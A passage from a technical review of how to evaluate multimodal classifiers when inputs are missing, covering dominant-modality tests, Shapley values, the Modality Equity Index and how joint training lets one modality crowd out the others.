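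When every modality is missing, the model's prediction is a poor estimate of chance performance. Hu and colleagues point out that an all-zero input always produces the same prediction, which depends on arbitrary details of training such as the initial weights. They use the most common class instead.

When a modality is missing, the best possible score can be far below the score on complete inputs. Eisenhardt and colleagues built a dataset in which each sample consists of two images of the same shape, and the label combines that shape with the texture in the first image. Ten shapes and ten textures make 100 classes, so chance is 1%. The second image shows the shape but not the texture, so a model that sees only this image cannot exceed 10%, and a score of 9% would be close to the best possible.

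With real data, nobody knows the limit exactly. *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data* (2023) describes how to estimate shared and unique information from labelled examples of each modality, without first training a multimodal model. The estimates are in bits, which don't convert directly to accuracy.

A single-modality reference is usually more practical, and the same idea works for pairs. In the sentiment example, the tester could train a new classifier on audio and video only. If it got 74% while the original model got 60% from the same inputs, 10 of the 24 points lost without text would reflect information that the new classifier couldn't replace, and 14 would reflect the original model's poor use of audio and video. If the new classifier got only 61%, there would be little evidence that the original model used them poorly.

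A high reference score is stronger evidence than a low one. If the reference classifier does badly, the modality may lack information, or the classifier may have been too small or badly trained. The reference classifier should at least have the same training data as the multimodal classifier and a similar encoder.

*Modality Invariant Multimodal Learning to Handle Missing Modalities* (2024) notes that multimodal models with missing inputs often score below their single-modality baselines, as the transformer of Ma and colleagues did on Food-101. *Missing Modality Prediction for Unpaired Multimodal Learning* (2024) reports the same for a model with separate text and image encoders when less than 10% of the test samples had both inputs.

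*Lluna* measures the combined system's accuracy minus that of a reference model as more inputs disappear, keeping one reference model fixed for each modality. Averaged over seven existing ways of combining models, this difference fell on all eight tasks between complete inputs and a single remaining modality. On six of them it became negative, meaning the reference model was more accurate.

### Deciding whether a modality is dominant

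The definition of a dominant modality requires that its absence cost the model most of its performance above chance, whatever else is present. To apply this to a modality m, let c be the chance level and S any non-empty combination without m. The share of performance lost without m is

L(m, S) = (v(S with m) − v(S)) / (v(S with m) − c).

The procedure is:

1. Check that the score on complete inputs exceeds chance by clearly more than the variation between seeds. If it doesn't, stop, because there is no performance to explain.
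2. Calculate L(m, S) for each modality m and every S without it. Skip any case where v(S with m) is itself close to chance.
3. List the modalities for which every remaining share is above one half. If there is only one, call it dominant.
4. If there are several, call none of them dominant. The model apparently needs them together.
5. If there are none, treat pairs of modalities as if each pair were a single modality and repeat steps 2 and 3. Then try larger groups.
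6. If one modality is dominant, train a reference classifier on all the others. If it clearly beats the original model on those inputs, the original has hidden dependence.

In the sentiment example, the share for text is 71% when audio and video both remain and 84% when only one of them does. The share for audio is 6% when text remains, with or without video, and 50% when only video remains. The shares for video are the same, with audio and video swapped. Text is therefore dominant, and if the reference for audio and video gets 74%, the model has a hidden dependence on text.

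For the activity classifier, no single modality qualifies, because removing one motion sensor does not lower the score when the other is present. Treated as a pair, the motion sensors account for 95% of the performance above chance. In the XOR example, both inputs qualify at step 3, so neither is dominant.

The threshold of one half just makes "most" exact. A tester should report the shares as well as the verdict, because 51% and 95% are very different degrees of dependence.

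The scores do not settle every case. With duplicate sensors, for example, they show that the model needs at least one, but not which one it uses when both are present. It might average them, or read one and switch to the other only when the first fails. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) describes the same difficulty for individual features, where there is no unambiguous way to divide credit among several that carry exactly the same information.

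Other cases are too close to call. With 1,000 test clips, an accuracy of 66% has a margin of error of about three points. If the sentiment classifier had scored 66% without text, the share lost would have been 53%, with a plausible range of 44% to 62%. More test data would settle this, and training with more seeds might too if the variation comes from training.

A model that fails on every incomplete input is also hard to interpret. Step 4 would suggest that it needs all its modalities together, but the placeholders alone may be causing the failures. If the single-modality references score well, the information is not purely complementary, and the problem is more likely to be in the model or the test.

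Each score covers the whole test set, so it can hide that a model may rely on different modalities for different samples. A sentiment classifier might use the words for most clips but the face for the few in which the speaker says almost nothing. Text would then be dominant overall, although removing the video would ruin the predictions for those few clips. To find such cases, the tester has to keep each sample's prediction for every combination and check which predictions change.

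## Scores that condense the table into one number

Seven scores are easy to read, but a benchmark with many systems and tasks produces far more. *Lluna* compares 21 systems on eight tasks, for a total of 1,260 combination scores, and ranks the systems by one average per task. Any such summary discards part of the table, and some discard the part that would reveal a dominant modality. The sentiment classifier from the previous section shows what each summary keeps. It scores 84% with text, audio and video, 82% with text and either audio or video, 60% with audio and video, 80% with text alone, and 55% with audio or video alone. Chance is 50%.

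### Average, worst case and spread

The simplest summary is the mean of v(S) over all combinations, which is 71.1% for this classifier. *Lluna* excludes the complete input from the average and calls the score Mean-Missing, which would be 69.0% here. Both scores weight every combination equally, so they predict performance in use only if all combinations are about equally common.

Two systems with nearly the same mean can have opposite weaknesses. On the CMU-MOSI film reviews, which are rated from −3 to +3, *Lluna* reports a Mean-Missing error of 0.97 for its own method and 1.00 for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a general-purpose model that accepts text, sound and video. *Lluna*'s method had an error of 0.82 with only the transcript and 1.48 with only the video, while Qwen's errors were 1.73 and 1.11. *Lluna*'s method is therefore the better choice if cameras and microphones are likely to fail, and Qwen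 is probably better if the transcript is likely to be missing.

The worst combination score is the minimum of v(S), here 55%. It is useful when a single bad failure would be serious, but it often measures the least informative modality instead of the model. On UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humour, *Lluna* reports results for 15 systems that combine the same set of pretrained models. Video alone gave the lowest or joint lowest score for 14 of them. Those 14 systems scored between 49.6% and 58.0% on video alone, and between 62.6% and 77.6% on complete inputs. Facial video without sound may carry little information about humour. The minimum is more useful when restricted to failures that can really happen. If the sentiment classifier never loses more than one input, its worst case is 60%.

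Lin and colleagues summarise their random protocol with competence, the mean performance across levels of missing data, and resilience, the standard deviation across those levels. As the probability that each modality goes missing rises from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the sentiment classifier's expected accuracy falls from 81.2% to 75.8%, 71.1%, 67.4% and 64.5%. Competence is therefore 72.0% and resilience 5.9 points. The standard deviation of the seven combination scores is more than twice as large, at 12.7 points, because each level of missing data averages over several combinations.

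The name "resilience" is confusing because a higher value means a less resilient model. A low value isn't always good. A classifier that gives every clip the same label has a perfect standard deviation of zero. If the sentiment classifier improved from 84% to 90% on complete inputs and stayed the same on everything else, its score would worsen from 5.9 to 7.5 points.

None of these numbers shows which combination produced which score. The table below compares the sentiment classifier with a second invented classifier that has the same seven scores, but with two of them swapped.

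| Available | Depends on text (%) | Needs any two inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, audio and video | 84 | 84 |
| Text and audio | 82 | 82 |
| Text and video | 82 | 82 |
| Audio and video | 60 | 80 |
| Text | 80 | 60 |
| Audio | 55 | 55 |
| Video | 55 | 55 |

The two classifiers have the same mean, minimum and standard deviation across their seven scores, but removing the text lowers one classifier's score by 24 points and the other's by only 4. Competence and resilience do differ, but both favour the classifier that depends on text. The other has a competence of 71.1% and a resilience of 8.4 points. This ranking is correct if all three inputs fail equally often, because the text-dependent classifier performs better when two are missing at once, but it is misleading for anyone mainly concerned about losing the transcript.

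### The Shapley value

A summary of how much each modality contributes has to account for which inputs were present. The Shapley value does this by averaging the change in the score when a modality is added, over every possible order of adding the modalities one at a time (six orders for three modalities).

| Order of arrival | Text adds | Audio adds | Video adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, audio, video | 30 | 2 | 2 |
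| Text, video, audio | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Audio, text, video | 27 | 5 | 2 |
| Video, text, audio | 27 | 2 | 5 |
| Audio, video, text | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Video, audio, text | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 27 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With many modalities, it is quicker to group the orders by which modalities have already arrived. The Shapley value of modality m is then

φ(m) = Σ [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S with m) − v(S)),

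where the sum runs over every set S without m, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modalities in S come before m. For text this gives

(80 − 50)/3 + (82 − 55)/6 + (82 − 55)/6 + (84 − 60)/3 = 27.

The credits add up to 34 in every order, so the Shapley values do too (27 + 3.5 + 3.5 = 84 − 50). Text accounts for 79% of the performance above chance. For the classifier that needs any two inputs, the values are 13.7 for text and 10.2 each for audio and video. Shapley values therefore distinguish the two models, which the simpler summaries could not do.

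Hu and colleagues list four properties that make this a fair division, and no other rule has all four. The values add up to the total; two modalities that always contribute equally get equal values; a modality that adds the same amount to every combination gets that amount; and when two scores are added together, each modality's value is the sum of its values under the two scores.

Shapley values split credit fairly among the inputs, but they may not predict what happens when an input fails. In the previous section's activity classifier, two motion sensors on the same wrist duplicated each other and a microphone added almost nothing. Each motion sensor has a Shapley value of 19.7 points, but losing one doesn't lower performance while the other works, and losing both lowers it by 38 points.

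### The score with no inputs

The Shapley value requires a score for the empty set, where every modality is missing, and the test doesn't produce one. In their SHAPE scores, Hu and colleagues use the accuracy of always predicting the most common class instead of the model's accuracy on an all-zero input.

The choice can shift the values by more than the smaller contributions. Suppose 60% of the test clips were negative. A model that happened to answer "negative" to an empty input would score 60%, and one that answered "positive" would score 40%. The empty set has a weight of one third in each Shapley value, so this 20-point difference would shift every modality's value by 6.7 points, which is more than audio's value of 3.5 in the example.

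SHAPE then divides each Shapley value by the accuracy on complete inputs so that different models can be compared. The sentiment classifier's text score becomes 27/84, or 32%, and its audio and video scores become 4% each. These add up to 40%, not 100%, because the accuracy on complete inputs includes the accuracy available by chance.

This makes the scores hard to compare across datasets. Hu and colleagues tested a transformer that joins its inputs at the first layer on B-T4SA, a set of tweets with images, and on the sound and transcripts of CMU-MOSEI, a set of sentiment clips. The text score was 64.4 on the tweets and 11.5 on the clips, although text supplied nearly all of the model's improvement over always giving the same answer on both. As Hu and colleagues recognise, the score for the clips is low because the classes are imbalanced. Always answering "positive" is right for 71.0% of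 the clips, and the model got 80.2%. Dividing by the points above this constant answer instead would give text 99% on the tweets and 100% on the clips.

### Overlap and cooperation between pairs

A Shapley value also mixes a modality's contribution on its own with its contribution alongside other modalities. Suppose a classifier scores 90% with modalities A and B together and 50% with neither. With only one of them, it scores 90% if their information is shared and 50% if it is complementary, but each modality's Shapley value is 20 points in both cases.

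The pair interaction distinguishes these cases by turning the previous section's rough comparison of a pair with its two members into a formula. With only two modalities, it is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅),

where v(∅) is the score with no inputs. This is 90 − 90 − 90 + 50 = −40 when the information is shared and 90 − 50 − 50 + 50 = +40 when it is complementary. With a third modality, the tester calculates the same difference with that modality absent and again with it present, and averages the two. In the sentiment example, text and audio have an interaction of −3 points, and so do text and video. Audio and video have an interaction of zero. SHAPE's cooperation score for a pair is the same quantity, apart from scaling.

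Hu and colleagues found the clearest cooperation on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They treated the two sentences as separate modalities. Three models that combined the sentences before the last step had accuracies of 82% to 85% and cooperation scores of 43 to 52. A late-fusion model, which combined them only at the end, had an accuracy of 69.8% and a cooperation score of 10.6. A classifier given only the second sentence reached 66.3%, so the late-fusion model gained little from the first. The Shapley scores alone would have shown that it relied mainly on the second sentence, and the cooperation score helps explain its low accuracy.

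### Contributions to individual samples

Shapley values can also describe individual samples. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, describe two video clips of motorcycling. Sound can matter more for the clip where the motorcycle is hard to see, and the picture can matter more for the one where its wheel is clear. They also built a dataset of 10 classes in which sound and picture contribute about equally on average, although their contributions differ between samples.

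Calculating a Shapley value for each sample requires a score for a single prediction. The obvious choice is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The sample values then average to the Shapley value for accuracy, provided the empty set is treated the same way in both cases. Wei and colleagues instead score a correct answer by the number of modalities available, so a correct prediction with all three inputs earns 3 points, which are divided among the modalities.

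The formula can give points to inputs the model ignores, because adding an ignored input to a correct prediction still raises the count. Suppose the sentiment classifier gets a clip right whenever it has the text and wrong otherwise. Audio and video never change the outcome, but they get half a point each, while text gets 2. If a model instead answers "positive" whatever its input, each modality gets exactly 1 point on every positive clip, which looks like perfect cooperation, and 0 points on every negative clip, where every prediction is wrong. Wei and colleagues treat any value below 1 as a low contribution, so their rule would flag the ignored audio and video in the first case. For the second model, it would flag nothing on the positive clips and all three modalities on the negative clips.

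*Lluna* uses finer scores for its analysis. On classification tasks, a sample's score is the log of the probability the model gives the correct class, and with no inputs every class is equally likely. On sentiment ratings, the score is the negative absolute error, and the prediction with no inputs is zero. The analysis evaluates one fixed model on every combination of modalities, so the Shapley values are exact for that model.

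One task was to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Clinical data contributed 0.231 on the logarithmic scale, PET scans 0.178 and MRI scans 0.094. Together they raised the typical probability of the correct answer (its geometric mean) from 50% to about 83%. The interaction between clinical data and PET was −0.174, so each adds less when the other is present.

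On CMU-MOSI, text reduced the error by 0.276 on average and audio by 0.171, while video increased it by 0.054. However, text made the largest contribution in only 53% of clips. Audio contributed most in 34%, and video contributed most in 13% despite increasing the error on average.

On WorldSense, a set of questions about videos, subtitles contributed more than sound or picture on 53% of them, and their median contribution was positive. Their mean contribution was −0.007, which misleadingly suggests that the model could do without them. Subtitles presumably did serious harm on some of the other questions. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a few confident mistakes can cancel many small gains. A tester who uses this score should report the median and the share of positive contributions as well as the mean, as *Lluna* does.

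### Intervals for the Shapley value

A Shapley value of 3.5 points means little if another sample or another training run could give 0 or 7. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, attach a range to each modality's contribution. The procedure is:

1. Split the data into a training half and a calibration half.
2. Train a separate model for every combination of modalities on the training half.
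3. For each calibration sample, calculate how much each combination reduces the prediction error compared with using no inputs, and turn these reductions into Shapley values.
4. Fit curves that predict a low and a high quantile of the Shapley value from the features of the sample.
5. For a new sample, report the range between the two curves.

The method builds on conformal inference, which uses held-out data to set the width of an interval so that it contains the true value with a chosen frequency. Conformal inference does not assume a particular distribution. Here the width can depend on the input, so a modality's interval may be narrow for one patient and wide for another.

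Because step 2 retrains the classifier for each combination, the values measure how much a modality can contribute, not how well a single trained classifier performs when modalities are missing. Sound and video could receive high values even if the classifier in use had a severe hidden dependence on text.

In one experiment, Chandy and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into nine patches and treated each patch as a modality, which gives 511 non-empty combinations. To limit computation, they trained each network for only one pass through the data. The central patch was the most important on average. When limited to one patch per image, the method usually selected the central one, but for some images it selected another.

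Chandy and colleagues also test whether a modality matters within groups of patients. They predicted the cognitive scores of people in an Alzheimer's study from amyloid, tau and MRI measurements. The p-value for MRI was 0.0002 for women and 1.00 for men. Their formula gives a p-value near 1 only when the estimated contribution is clearly below zero, so the result for men is more than a lack of evidence that MRI helps. Some other p-values are as low as 10⁻¹⁴, with a calibration set of about 175 people. The test treats smooth fitted values as independent measurements, so these numbers probably overstate the certainty.

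The intervals cover the contribution to a new sample with the trained models held fixed, so they don't measure how much the values would change after retraining. For the combination test, the tester can estimate the uncertainty from both sampling and retraining more simply by drawing random sets of test samples with replacement, recalculating the whole table and its Shapley values for each set, and repeating this for every training seed. Each draw should use the same samples for all combinations, because the Shapley value depends on differences between scores.

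### The Modality Equity Index

A Shapley analysis still gives one number for each modality. Pham and colleagues propose the Modality Equity Index (MEI), which reduces the whole table to a single measure of how evenly the modalities contribute. The calculation is:

1. For each modality, list every combination that lacks it, and subtract each score from the score on complete inputs.
2. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of these losses.
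3. Divide the mean by the standard deviation, adding a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, and ignore the sign.
4. Divide each result by the sum for all modalities, so that they become shares p that add up to 1.
5. Calculate H = −log Σ p², which is largest when the shares are equal.
6. Calculate MEI = (log M − H) / log M.

For the sentiment classifier, the first four steps give:

| | Text | Audio | Video |
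|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in combinations without it | 24, 29, 29 | 2, 4, 29 | 2, 4, 29 |
| Mean loss | 27.3 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Standard deviation | 2.4 | 12.3 | 12.3 |
| Mean divided by standard deviation | 11.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share p | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

H is then 0.29, log 3 is 1.10, and the MEI is about 0.74.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, the text and the printed formula give such a value opposite meanings. The text describes 0 as one modality dominating and 1 as perfectly balanced contributions. Under the formula, however, the MEI is 0 when the shares are equal, because H equals log M, and 1 when one modality has the entire share, because H is 0. So under the formula 0.74 indicates strong dominance, but a reader who follows the text would take it as a sign of balance.

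The contradiction affects the paper's findings. Pham and colleagues report values mostly below 25% on IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations labelled with emotions, and typically between 70% and 90% on CMU-MOSI. They conclude that the models use their modalities unevenly on IEMOCAP and more evenly on CMU-MOSI. That conclusion should be reversed if their code calculates the printed formula, but it stands if the code calculates H / log M and the formula is a misprint. Readers need to check the code before using the values.

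Two findings suggest that the formula is right and the paper's wording is wrong. First, text dominates many models on CMU-MOSI, as Lin and colleagues found by removing it, so high MEI values on that dataset fit the formula better. This evidence is indirect, because the models were different. Second, in the paper's own test with only sound and video, one model's MEI rose from 41% to 77% after training with unequal missing rates, which Pham and colleagues describe as strong dominance. Under the formula, this rise means that the shares of the two modalities changed from about 79/21 to 92/8. On the opposite scale, it would mean that they changed from 86/14 to a more even 71/29.

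Step 1 of the index is a problem even after its direction is settled. The average loss for audio is 11.7 points, although adding audio never raises the score by more than 5. This happens because one of the combinations without audio is video alone, which also lacks text. Its 29-point loss comes mostly from the missing text, but the index also counts it toward audio's average. A modality that the model ignores would still have a positive average loss if another modality mattered. The Shapley value avoids this because it compares only combinations that are identical except for the modality being scored.

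Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the index sensitive to small errors, since text's share is large partly because its three losses are similar as well as large. With 1,000 test clips, the score of 60% for audio and video has a margin of error of about three points. A score of 57% would give an MEI of 0.89 and a score of 63% would give 0.60, while text's Shapley value would move only from 28 to 26. Reported MEI values do vary a lot between training runs. For one method on CMU-MOSI, the average was 51% with a standard deviation of 36 points.

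The index also doesn't measure the size of the effects. If every score in the sentiment example were ten times closer to chance, with 53.4% on complete inputs, the MEI would still be about 0.74. Because step 3 drops the sign, a modality that consistently harms the predictions also counts as a contributor.

The MEI detects some real differences. It is close to 0 for the classifier that needs any two inputs and 0.74 for the one that depends on text. But the Shapley values show the same contrast, are less sensitive to noise, and also identify which modality the classifier depends on.

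### Which score to report

The right summary depends on what the reader needs to know.

| Question | Score | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is the model under the expected failures? | Mean of v(S), weighted by how often each combination occurs | 71.1% with equal weights |
| How bad can a failure be? | Lowest v(S) among the failures that can occur | 55%, or 60% if only one input fails |
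| How do the modalities share the credit? | Shapley values | 27, 3.5 and 3.5 points |
| Do two modalities overlap or work together? | Pair interaction | −3 points for text with audio |
| Is one modality dominant? | Smallest share of performance lost without it | 71% for text |

The last row uses the shares L(m, S) from the previous section. A large Shapley value is not enough to show dominance, because it is an average and the modality may still be easy to replace in some combinations. Detecting hidden dependence with any of these scores requires a reference classifier.

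Researchers should publish the full table alongside any score, because readers can't reconstruct the table from the scores. With the table, readers can calculate every score in this section except those that need individual predictions or retrained models. They may also need a different summary. A hospital that often lacks PET scans, for example, can apply its own weights to the published combinations. The table would also let readers recalculate the MEI and determine the direction of its reported scale.

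For most models the table is short, with seven numbers for three modalities and 15 for four, each with its spread across seeds. For the 19 body-worn sensors, the scores belong in a data file, along with a list of the combinations tested. If the researchers also release the prediction for each sample, others can calculate sample-level contributions and margins of error without running the model again.

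## How training makes one modality dominant

Combination scores can show that a finished model depends on one modality, but not how the dependence arose. If one modality is easier to learn than the rest, the model can fit the training labels before the other encoders have learned much. A modality that appears in more training samples can also become dominant, because an encoder learns only from samples that contain its modality. A modality may instead dominate simply because it is the most informative, which is easy to mistake for an effect of training in experiments with missing data.

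### How an easy modality stops the others from learning

Suppose a sentiment classifier has one encoder for the transcript and one for the face. Each encoder gives a clip a score. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a probability that the clip is positive:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_text + s_face)).

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight did. For a positive clip with a loss of −log p, the gradient for a weight w in the face encoder is

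(p − 1) · ∂s_face/∂w.

The gradient for a weight in the text encoder has the same first factor, the prediction error p − 1. Both encoders therefore learn from the same error, and either one can reduce it to near zero, which leaves little gradient for the other.

At the start, both scores are near 0, so p is 0.5 and the size of the error is 0.5. If the text encoder soon gives the clip a score of 4, p rises to 0.982 and the error shrinks to 0.018. The face encoder's training signal is then 28 times weaker than at the start, although the encoder may have learned nothing. If it were trained alone, it would still have the full error to learn from.

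A large network can memorise the correct answer for each misleading transcript in the training clips. This removes the error that should otherwise force the model to use the face. Memorised answers don't carry over to new clips, where the face might have helped.

In *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers*, Du, Li and colleagues (2021) derived the same result for many classes and measured the effect on VGGSound, a set of videos each labelled with one of 309 sounds. They trained an audio encoder and a video encoder together, froze both, and trained a new linear classifier on each to see what each encoder had learned.

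| Encoder | Accuracy on training clips (%) | Accuracy on test clips (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Audio, trained alone | 99.95 | 46.0 |
| Audio, trained jointly | 88.6 | 43.5 |
| Video, trained alone | 99.5 | 23.8 |
| Video, trained jointly | 34.7 | 15.9 |

The joint network classified 99.9% of its training clips correctly, so the video encoder had almost no error left to learn from. The network still scored 49.5% on the test clips, better than audio alone, and a developer who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect a problem with the video encoder.

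In a more direct test of the mechanism, they trained the joint network while pushing one of its encoders to imitate the same encoder trained alone. Helping the audio encoder lowered the video encoder's test accuracy from 15.9% to 9.0%, and helping the video encoder lowered the audio encoder's from 43.5% to 40.8%. This is expected when the encoders share an error, because each one leaves less error for the other to learn from as it improves. Helping both at once raised the video encoder's accuracy to 24.8% and the whole network's to 53.5%.

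*On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) calls the problem modality laziness. It reports that jointly trained encoders were worse than separately trained ones in every case, regardless of the optimizer. Two methods designed to balance the modalities, Gradient-Blending and OGM-GE, did not solve the problem. One common remedy is to train each encoder alone first. *M3D-BFS* (2026), which analyses brain networks from two kinds of connection data, uses encoders trained this way to guide the joint ones. On VGGSound, a classifier trained on top of two separately trained encoders reached 50.8%, and modality dropout reached 51.4%.

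### Why a small head start can decide the outcome

The shared error explains why a lagging encoder stops learning, but not which encoder gets ahead. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) study this question and prove a result for a simplified network that adds the outputs of two one-layer encoders. In their data model, each class has a characteristic feature in each modality. The encoders start with small random weights, so some neurons already match a feature slightly by chance.

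Let Γ be the strongest match between a class's feature and any of the neurons for that class in one encoder. Early in training, each step changes it to about

Γ + η · A · Γ^(q−1),

where η is the learning rate, A reflects the strength of the feature in the data, and q is at least 3. The power comes from an activation function that nearly ignores weak inputs, so a neuron with a better match learns faster. If q is 3 and A is the same for both encoders, one that starts at 0.011 reaches 1 when one that starts at 0.010 has reached only about 0.10. A 10% lead has become a tenfold lead. The loss then falls quickly, and the lagging encoder stays near its starting point until training is almost over.

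The modality with the larger initial value of Γ · d^(1/(q−2)) becomes dominant, where d measures the strength of its signal in the training data. A stronger signal makes a modality more likely to dominate, but the weaker one always has some chance of dominating because of its random initial weights. The dominant modality could therefore change between training seeds, which is another reason to repeat the combination test with several seeds.

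Modalities also compete separately for each class. A network could learn to recognise dogs by sound and guitars by sight, so that one modality dominates within each class but neither might dominate overall. Scores for each class would reveal this. In an experiment on classifying items from images and text, Huang and colleagues found classes, such as "fabric", on which the jointly trained image encoder had an accuracy of zero, although a model trained only on images classified some items in those classes correctly.

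The theorem is weaker than the paper's description of it. It guarantees that a losing encoder has an error rate of at least 1/K for K classes. The paper likens this to random guessing, but random guessing has an error rate of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 1%, which an encoder could have by failing on a single class. The theory also predicts that joint training does no better than the best single modality, but on VGGSound it did 3.5 points better. Real networks evidently learn something from the losing modality, and many start from pretrained encoders, which the theorem doesn't cover.

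### How missing data reduces a modality's share of training

An encoder learns nothing from a sample that lacks its modality. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *BALM*, show that if a modality is missing at random from a share r of the samples, and each encoder has its own loss, the expected gradient for that modality's encoder is (1 − r) times its value with complete data. Other things being equal, an encoder whose modality is missing from 80% of samples has an expected gradient a quarter the size of one whose modality is missing from 20%.

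In a classifier that adds its encoders' outputs, the shared error matters too. The expected gradient becomes

(1 − r) · average of (error × sensitivity of the encoder's output to its weights),

where the average covers only samples that contain the modality. Frequency and difficulty can therefore reinforce each other. If a rare modality always appears alongside a common one, the common one may already have removed most of the error by the time the rare one has had enough samples to learn from. Samples that contain the rare modality without the common one are more useful, because their error is still large. Modality dropout creates such samples deliberately, which probably explains much of its effect.

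Many developers train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each gradient by its recent size. This partly offsets the effect of smaller gradients on step size, but it can't make up for the smaller number of distinct examples.

### When the rare modality dominates

In Eisenhardt and colleagues' skin-lesion example, which they did not test, the less common modality is the stronger one. The tissue images show cellular detail, so a classifier may come to rely on them even though they require a biopsy.

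The theory of modality competition suggests why a modality with a stronger signal might dominate one that appears in more samples. The quantity d sums the q-th power of a modality's signal over the training samples, and a sample without the modality adds nothing. If q is 3, a signal twice as strong would make up for appearing in one eighth as many samples. This is an extrapolation, because the theorem assumes complete data. Doctors biopsy lesions that look suspicious, and photographs may separate these less well than they separate lesions in general, which would further favour the tissue images.

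Nguyen and colleagues trained MMGCN, a network that recognises emotions in conversation, with language missing from 70% of samples, audio from 50% and video from 30%. They then tested it on every combination of modalities, using IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations, with six emotion labels.

| Available at test time | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Language, audio and video | 65.2 |
| Language and audio | 64.5 |
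| Language and video | 62.0 |
| Audio and video | 32.3 |
| Language | 61.9 |
| Audio | 31.1 |
| Video | 19.8 |

Language dominates even though it was the rarest modality in training. If chance is one in six, removing language eliminates between 68% and 93% of the performance above chance, depending on which other modalities are present. On the CMU-MOSEI sentiment clips, the same kind of network scored 62.9% without language, about what it would get by giving every clip the same label.

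Language is also the most informative modality here, so dominance alone doesn't show that training went wrong. Reference versions of the network, trained on only audio and video, help to check whether it did. They scored between 47% and 51% with the same missing rate for audio, compared with 32% for the jointly trained network. The comparison isn't exact, because the reference versions included BALM's corrections to training. One of those corrections, which rescales each modality's features using averages from all of them, raised the joint network's score on audio and video to 42.9% but lowered its score on complete inputs by one point. The original network probably failed to learn usable information from the audio and video, so this is likely a case of hidden dependence.

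In *REMIND*, Wu, Shuai and Shen (2026) made each of four kinds of eye-clinic data rare in turn by removing it from 80% of otherwise complete records. When retinal photographs were rare, a basic model scored 81.5% on records that had them and 68.1% on the others. For each of the other three modalities, the model scored no higher on records that had it than on those that didn't. The missing rate was the same every time, so frequency cannot explain why only retinal photographs raised the score. However, the samples were small, with perhaps 20 test records per run containing the rare modality.

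### Testing unequal missing rates with the same average

If frequency matters, changing only how the missing data are distributed should change a model's accuracy. In MissBench, Pham and colleagues test this on three English datasets (CMU-MOSI, CMU-MOSEI and IEMOCAP) and one Chinese one, CH-SIMS. They compare equal missing rates of 30%, 50% and 70% with unequal rates that have about the same average:

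| Equal rate (%) | Audio (%) | Video (%) | Language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 70 | 40 | 80 | 90 |

Accuracy usually fell when the modalities had unequal missing rates. On CMU-MOSI at the lowest level, the accuracy of Ada2I, a method meant to balance the modalities during training, fell from 70.4% to 57.5%. On IEMOCAP at the middle level, the accuracy of GCNet, which uses the surrounding conversation to handle missing data, fell from 75.3% to 65.2%. The accuracy of MCE, a method designed for unequal missing rates, did not fall on CMU-MOSI at the highest level, where it was 57.4% with equal rates and 58.0% with unequal rates.

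Always answering "negative" on CMU-MOSI gets nearly 58%, so MCE's accuracy had little room to fall, which weakens its result. MCE also held steady on IEMOCAP at the highest level (53.8% and 54.4%), where it was well above chance for four emotions. Three of the other five methods also did slightly better there with unequal rates, probably because those rates doubled the share of samples with audio, from 30% to 60%, which made up for the loss of language.

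Language always has the highest missing rate in these comparisons. Pham and colleagues chose this to reflect its dominant role in such models, but it means the unequal rates also remove more of the best input. The paper's data-loading code applies the same masking routine to the training, validation and test sets, so a fall in accuracy reflects both poorer training and a harder test.

The harder test could account for the whole fall. The six methods on CMU-MOSI lost 7.1 points on average. The invented sentiment classifier from the earlier sections also loses 7.1 points under the lowest pair of rates, although its weights are fixed. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a harder test can cause a loss of this size without any effect on training.

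The paper's appendix contains a better test, in which the same three rates apply to the modalities in a different order. These are the results on CMU-MOSI:

| Modality missing most often | Audio, video and language missing (%) | Ada2I (%) | Average of six methods (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30, 30, 30 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| Language | 10, 20, 60 | 57.5 | 61.6 |
| Video | 10, 60, 20 | 71.3 | 72.8 |
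| Audio | 60, 10, 20 | 73.5 | 73.1 |

All six methods did better when audio or video was the rarest modality than when the rates were equal. Unequal rates can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether language becomes more common or rarer.

BALM's results allow a closer comparison, because they include unequal missing rates that leave the rate for language unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues tried all six ways of assigning missing rates of 30%, 50% and 70% to the three modalities, and state that they masked the test data at the same rates. The table gives GCNet's accuracy, with two results in each of the first three rows because audio and video can swap rates.

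| Language missing (%) | Audio and video missing (%) | IEMOCAP (%) | CMU-MOSEI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 and 70 | 61.61, 59.64 | 82.64, 83.76 |
| 50 | 30 and 70 | 58.04, 59.09 | 81.43, 81.45 |
| 70 | 30 and 50 | 56.81, 56.81 | 78.23, 78.34 |
| 50 | 50 and 50 | 58.68 | 81.44 |

When language was missing from 50% of samples, making the missing rates of the other two modalities unequal had almost no effect. But language isn't always the only modality that matters. In MissBench, GCNet scored 68.0% on IEMOCAP with language missing from 50% of samples and video from 80%, compared with 75.3% when the missing rates were equal.

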